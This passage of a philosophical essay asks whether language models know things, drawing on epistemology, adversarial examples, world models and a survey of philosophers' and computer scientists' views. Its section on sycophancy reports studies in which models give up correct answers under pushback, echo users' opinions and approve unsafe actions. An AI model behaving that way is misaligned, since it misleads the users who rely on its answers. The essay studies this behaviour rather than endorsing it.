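Ratings depend on truth more than the argument claims. Raters notice some errors, especially easy ones such as a wrong answer to a sum. The theorem of Kalai and colleagues also suggests that models begin inventing facts, such as birthdays, before anyone rates them, because they learn to predict text. Knowing what a model was rewarded for is also not enough to tell what it does after training. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) use the term "redescription fallacy" for inferring that a model trained to predict text can only predict text. One could test whether a model is indifferent to truth by offering it pairs of equally polished answers, only one of which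 is true, and seeing whether it favours the true ones. Current models would surely pass on familiar facts and fail on many obscure ones.

DeVilling has a better point about how models express confidence. Suppose a model has 70% confidence in each of 50 answers and gets 35 right, but states all 50 as plain fact. Its confidence is calibrated, yet a user who trusts every answer will be wrong 30% of the time. This is a serious fault in a source of information, but it doesn't change why the model got 35 answers right, just as a surgeon's arrogance doesn't change why an operation succeeded.

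The motive requirement also excludes too much. Clark's nutcracker is a bird that buries thousands of seeds in autumn and can find many of them months later. It seems to know where they are, but it wants food, not truth. Likewise, a baby who looks for a toy under the right cushion wants the toy. Zagzebski could soften the requirement. As Nathan King reads her, a person needn't already have the virtue, provided that their belief comes from the sort of motivated inquiry a virtuous person would carry out. That helps with an impatient student who is careful for once, but not with the nutcracker, which isn't inquiring.

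Zharov may therefore be right that no model loves the truth. That would matter a great deal if we were asking whether to admire a model, and it would exclude models from the richer kind of knowledge that Zagzebski describes. But if a bird can find a seed through its memory without wanting the truth, a model can also get a sum right through its ability to add without wanting the truth.

### What evolution and training reward

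A critic could appeal to selection rather than motives. Evolution may have given the nutcracker an accurate memory because birds that misremembered went hungry. But training rewards a language model for predicting text and later for pleasing raters, so it isn't obvious why the model's internal states should match the facts.

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, examine whether models have beliefs. In their summary of the paper, *Still no lie detector for LLMs*, they say that recent arguments against the possibility that they do rest on a philosophical mistake. They argue that in many contexts, a system should track the truth to achieve some other goal. By "track" they mean keeping internal states in line with the facts, which is a looser sense than Nozick's. They conclude that whether language models have beliefs is largely an empirical question.

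Evolution doesn't select for truth for its own sake either. Suppose a rabbit hears a rustle, and one rustle in 20 is a fox. The rabbit loses 1 unit of energy if it bolts, and 100 if it stays put when there is a fox. Staying put loses 5 units on average, so the rabbit should bolt every time. If we treat bolting as a report of a fox, selection has produced a rabbit that is wrong 95% of the time.

Now suppose the rabbit can tell two sorts of rustle apart. Half of all rustles are of a sort that is always wind, and a tenth of the rest are foxes. If the rabbit ignores the first sort and bolts at the second, its average loss falls from 1 unit to 0.5. Selection therefore favors rabbits that pick up information about foxes, while also making them act as though foxes were more common than they are.

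Predicting text has a similar double effect. Suppose 70% of the passages that mention a goldfish's memory repeat the myth that it lasts three seconds. If a model gives the myth a probability *q*, its average error is

−0.7 ln *q* − 0.3 ln(1 − *q*)

This is lowest, at about 0.61, when *q* is 0.7, so the model does best by repeating the myth as often as people do. But suppose a quarter of the passages come from careful sources, which repeat the myth 10% of the time, and the rest from careless ones, which repeat it 90% of the time. A model that can distinguish the two can reduce its error to about 0.33. Training therefore rewards it for distinguishing careful writers from careless ones, though not for agreeing with the careful ones.

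Later training can supply that preference. Millière and Buckner describe Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Millière's argument that when people fine-tune a model on preferences that include factual accuracy, the process selects internal states because they represent the world. How well this works depends on how often the raters can tell what is true. A rabbit that ignores foxes eventually suffers for it, but a rater who doesn't notice a model's mistake may reward that mistake.

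### Models that agree with their users

Sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and agree with them even when they are wrong, is the most direct evidence that training can favour something other than truth. Researchers have usually blamed preference training, in which a model learns from people's choices between pairs of answers. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested that explanation in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, using three fairly small open models, SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, whose developers had released copies from each stage of training.

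They used three tests. In one, a model answered questions in mathematics and medicine, and another model then disputed its answers with increasingly forceful rebuttals. The score was the rate at which the tested model gave up a right answer for a wrong one. Another test measured how often a model's stated opinion on politics, philosophy or language research matched the user's. The third measured social sycophancy, such as accepting a doubtful premise or comforting a user who was in the wrong. Averaging the three models' results gives these percentages:

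| Test | After predicting text | After learning from sample answers | After preference training | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Giving up right answers | 68 | 55 | 52 | 52 |
| Matching the user's opinion | 72 | 85 | 89 | 93 |
| Social sycophancy | 47 | 78 | 79 | 78 |

Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. Most of the rise in social sycophancy came earlier, when the models learned to imitate sample answers that developers had chosen. Yang and colleagues also identified a pattern of activity in the models associated with sycophancy and measured how strongly each training collection activated it. In every model, the four collections that activated it most were all sets of sample answers. The researchers acknowledge that this doesn't prove those collections caused the behaviour.

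OLMo 3's scores show that rewarding correct answers may not solve the problem. After preference training, its developers trained it further by rewarding answers that a program could verify. It then matched users' opinions 93.5% of the time, up from 81.8%, and gave up right answers slightly more often. No program can mark a political opinion as correct, so these rewards did little to discourage the model from agreeing with users.

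Other results suggest that preference training can matter, depending on the preferences. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) reports that Shapira and Benade found this training can increase or reduce sycophancy, depending on the bias in the comparisons. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) cites a 2026 *Nature* article by Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, which reports that training models to be warm can make them less accurate and more sycophantic.

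A model that changes its answer after a user objects is not necessarily being sycophantic. *It's Not Always Sycophancy* (2026) examines how conformity varies with the model's uncertainty, whereas some earlier studies counted any change after pushback as sycophancy. A person who is only 55% sure of an answer may be right to reconsider when someone objects. The worrying cases are those where the model had good reason for its answer and the user gave no reason to doubt it.

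People also give way to pressure, as Asch's experiment showed, and models have to some extent learned this weakness from them. But it seems to be stronger in models, at least when people want approval. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) describes a study in which AI systems approved of users' actions more often than people did, even when those actions were unsafe or unethical.

Whether a model deserves credit for a correct answer depends on what it would have answered if the user had believed something else. Suppose a user says that she thinks the Tay Bridge fell in 1879 and asks whether this is right. The model deserves credit for agreeing if it would have corrected her had she said 1880. If it would have agreed just as readily with 1880, its answer is right because hers is, not because of its memory. An evaluator can check this by asking the question again with a different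 date. The same model may pass this test for one fact and fail it for another, so sycophancy is a reason to withhold credit for particular answers, not for all of its answers.

### Clocks, notebooks and new memories

People can also look at the world, while a language model may only have read about it. *Sense, Nonsense, and the Hadamard Paradox* argues that recognising patterns without contact with the world can't produce its own criteria for truth, and that only a thinker with a body can supply the missing connection. Millière and Buckner illustrate a similar worry with someone who looks up a word in a dictionary in a language they don't know. They find only more unknown words, and could keep looking those up without learning what any of them refers to.

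One reply is that text already connects its readers to the world. People can talk about Julius Caesar because a chain of speakers and writers leads back to him, and some philosophers think that a model's words can refer to things in the same way. Mollo and Millière go further and argue that a body and several senses are neither necessary nor sufficient for representing the world. The X-ray networks illustrate why they are not sufficient, since these networks received pictures of real lungs and still learned to recognise the hospital. The clock-addition network illustrates in a limited way why they are not necessary, since it learned arithmetic without seeing anything.

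Contact with the world matters for facts that change. DeVilling's model couldn't have known the time in Tokyo, but neither could a person shut in a room without a clock. If engineers connect the model to a clock, its answer can change every minute, and its answers are right partly because it reads the clock correctly. The clock explains at least as much of a person's success. Similarly, a camera can let the model tell whether a valve is open. The difference between people and models here is therefore one of equipment, and it has shrunk as more models have gained tools and the ability to process images.

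The human ability to keep learning is a difference that is harder to dismiss. The Technium, a website about technology, distinguishes intelligence derived from text from both a sense of the physical world and continuous memory and learning. A person who discovers that a colleague is unreliable can treat everything he says differently from then on, but a model with frozen weights can do this only if the lesson is stored outside those weights.

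Many systems now save notes between conversations. Zharov objects that added memory is stored data, not a biography. He thinks a human belief has special weight because it comes from a history of learning, disappointment and discussion. But a person with severe amnesia who can no longer form lasting memories can still know what he learned before. If he writes his new doctor's name in a notebook and reads it the next day, he can give the right name. Much of the credit belongs to the notebook, but he deserves some for keeping and using it.

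Zharov's contrast is more persuasive when a new fact ought to affect other beliefs. Suppose a model has a saved note that a supplier's measurements are wrong. A person who learned this would probably doubt last month's order as well as the next one. If the model corrects only the measurement in the note, its memory works as a list of exceptions, whereas revising its answers about earlier orders too would show that it had learned something closer to what a person would. There is little evidence on how well current systems make such revisions, so people and models may still differ considerably here.

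### Errors that hide an ability

The altered panda that a classifier took for a gibbon wouldn't have fooled a person, which suggests that human and artificial vision work very differently. But other pictures do fool people. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length look unequal because one has arrowheads pointing outwards and the other has them pointing inwards. They still look unequal to someone who has measured them. We still accept that people can see how long things are, because few lines in daily life have arrowheads.

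The two kinds of error also overlap a little. In 2018 Gamaleldin Elsayed and colleagues altered pictures to fool many different networks, then showed them to people for less than a tenth of a second. The alterations shifted people's choices too, for example between a cat and a dog. But people who can look for longer are usually right, and the changes were larger than those that can fool a single network. So being fooled by a picture designed to cause an error doesn't show that a viewer, human or machine, lacks an ability in ordinary conditions. Machines do have more of these weaknesses, though, and theirs are harder for people to predict.

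Psychologists and linguists distinguish performance, what someone does on an occasion, from competence, the underlying ability. Millière and Buckner point out that a good performance may come from a shortcut or a memorised answer rather than competence, and a bad one may have a cause unrelated to the ability being tested. For example, fluent English speakers who know the rule for verb agreement sometimes say "the key to the cabinets are missing" because the nearest noun is plural.

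The design of a test can also cause failures. Standard transformers failed almost completely on a test of understanding sentence structures absent from their training, such as longer chains of phrases like "the cup on the table in the room". Later researchers argued that the models had relied on accidental features of the answer format. When they removed these features without changing the meanings, the models did much better, so the original score had understated their ability.

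Beliefs can interfere with logic in a similar way. People and language models are both more likely to accept an invalid argument if its conclusion sounds true. One study that Millière and Buckner cite found that models can form a general circuit for solving syllogisms, simple arguments with two premises, but that knowledge stored elsewhere in the model can override it. A model that fails at a syllogism may therefore still have the circuit.

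However, researchers shouldn't excuse every error by appealing to an underlying competence. To show that a model has an ability despite a failure, they need to identify what interfered and show that the model succeeds without it. Suppose a model writes "the key are", a probe indicates that it has represented "key" as plural, and changing only that representation makes it write "the key is". This is good evidence that the model's rule for matching verbs to nouns was sound and that the mistake was in the rule's input. Without such evidence, the claim that the model has the ability is no better supported than the claim that it relied only on a shortcut.

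### Instrumental and worldly knowledge

One way to describe the remaining difference is that models and people have different kinds of knowledge. In *From task structures to world models*, Yildirim and Paul (2023) grant language models "instrumental knowledge", defined by a certain set of abilities. They contrast this with the "worldly" knowledge of human agents and ask how far instrumental knowledge incorporates the structured world models that cognitive scientists attribute to people.

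If language models had no world models, the contrast with human abilities would be sharp. Othello-GPT's editable board is the best evidence that a network can have one. Building on Yildirim and Paul, Millière and Buckner define a minimal world model as a representation that preserves the structure of things in the system's surroundings and affects its behaviour, and they think Othello-GPT appears to meet this definition. But it seems to rely on heuristics that sometimes conflict, so it may fail a stricter definition that requires coherence. There is also no evidence that it plays out future moves before choosing one. It is even more controversial whether general language models have similar representations of real places and things.

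People don't always meet the strict definition either. Most Americans who picture a map of their country place Reno, Nevada, east of San Diego because Nevada is east of California, but Reno is to the west. The mental map they build from a few rough facts is wrong here, though it is good enough for most journeys. The difference between instrumental and worldly knowledge is therefore better treated as a matter of degree. Crediting a system with a success requires only instrumental knowledge, since an ability can explain the success without a complete model of the world. Worldly knowledge matters when we want to know whether the system is likely to succeed in a situation nobody has tested.

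### What philosophers and computer scientists say

Disagreement over whether language models know anything may come partly from different definitions of knowledge. Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024), in *Defining Knowledge*, adapted five definitions to language models:

- **True belief:** the model believes a truth, along with everything that follows from it and nothing that contradicts it.
- **Justified true belief:** the model believes a truth and has a justification for it.
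- **Knowledge as basic:** knowledge can't be broken down into belief and other parts, and a model knows whatever is in its store of knowledge.
- **Virtue:** the model believes a truth, and only truthfulness motivates the belief.
- **Prediction:** the model's belief helps it make correct predictions about relevant matters.

In a test of some definitions of knowledge, Llama 3, a small open model from Meta, answered that platypuses are mammals, that platypuses lay eggs, and that mammals don't lay eggs. Under the strict true-belief definition, this contradiction means it doesn't know that platypuses are mammals. Under the justification definition it does know, because it could list the features that make a platypus a mammal and explain the exception. It also passes the prediction test, since most mammals don't lay eggs. Many people would give the same three answers, and few would deny that those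 people know platypuses are mammals, so the strict definition seems too strict for people as well.

All but one of these definitions explicitly require belief. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose conditions for calling an internal state belief-like, which Millière and Buckner list as accuracy, coherence, uniformity across subjects, and use by the model. In an earlier paper, Levinstein and Herrmann found that probes trained to separate true statements from false ones did worse than chance on the negations of those statements. *Truth is Universal* attributes this to true and false statements differing along two dimensions instead of one in several models. A detector built on both dimensions distinguished simple truths from falsehoods with 94% accuracy. The earlier failure may therefore have come from the probes, though a model may not use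 what a probe detects.

Fierro and colleagues also surveyed 105 people, of whom about half called themselves philosophers and just over a third computer scientists. About 62% of philosophers and 57% of computer scientists agreed with the virtue definition. Computer scientists agreed equally often with the definition of knowledge as justified true belief, but only 47% of philosophers did. Most philosophers (84%) rejected the idea that knowledge is basic.

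Both groups mostly accepted that things other than humans can know something, although the question was broad enough to include animals. They disagreed more about language models:

| Question | Philosophers: yes | Philosophers: no | Computer scientists: yes | Computer scientists: no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do language models know things now? | 11% | 54% | 34% | 31% |
| Could they in theory? | 24% | 33% | 55% | 21% |

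The rest were undecided or found the question unclear. The survey dates from 2024, so the answers about "now" concern much weaker models than today's. The answers about theory should be less outdated, but fewer than a quarter of philosophers said yes to that question.

Support for the virtue definition is hard to interpret because the label covers very different theories. The version Fierro and colleagues wrote for models follows Zagzebski and mentions motivation. A respondent who follows Sosa could agree that knowledge comes from intellectual virtue and count good eyesight as a virtue. Someone with Zagzebski's view would probably deny that a language model knows when the Tay Bridge fell, while someone with Sosa's might allow it, even if both agreed about how the model came to answer "1879".
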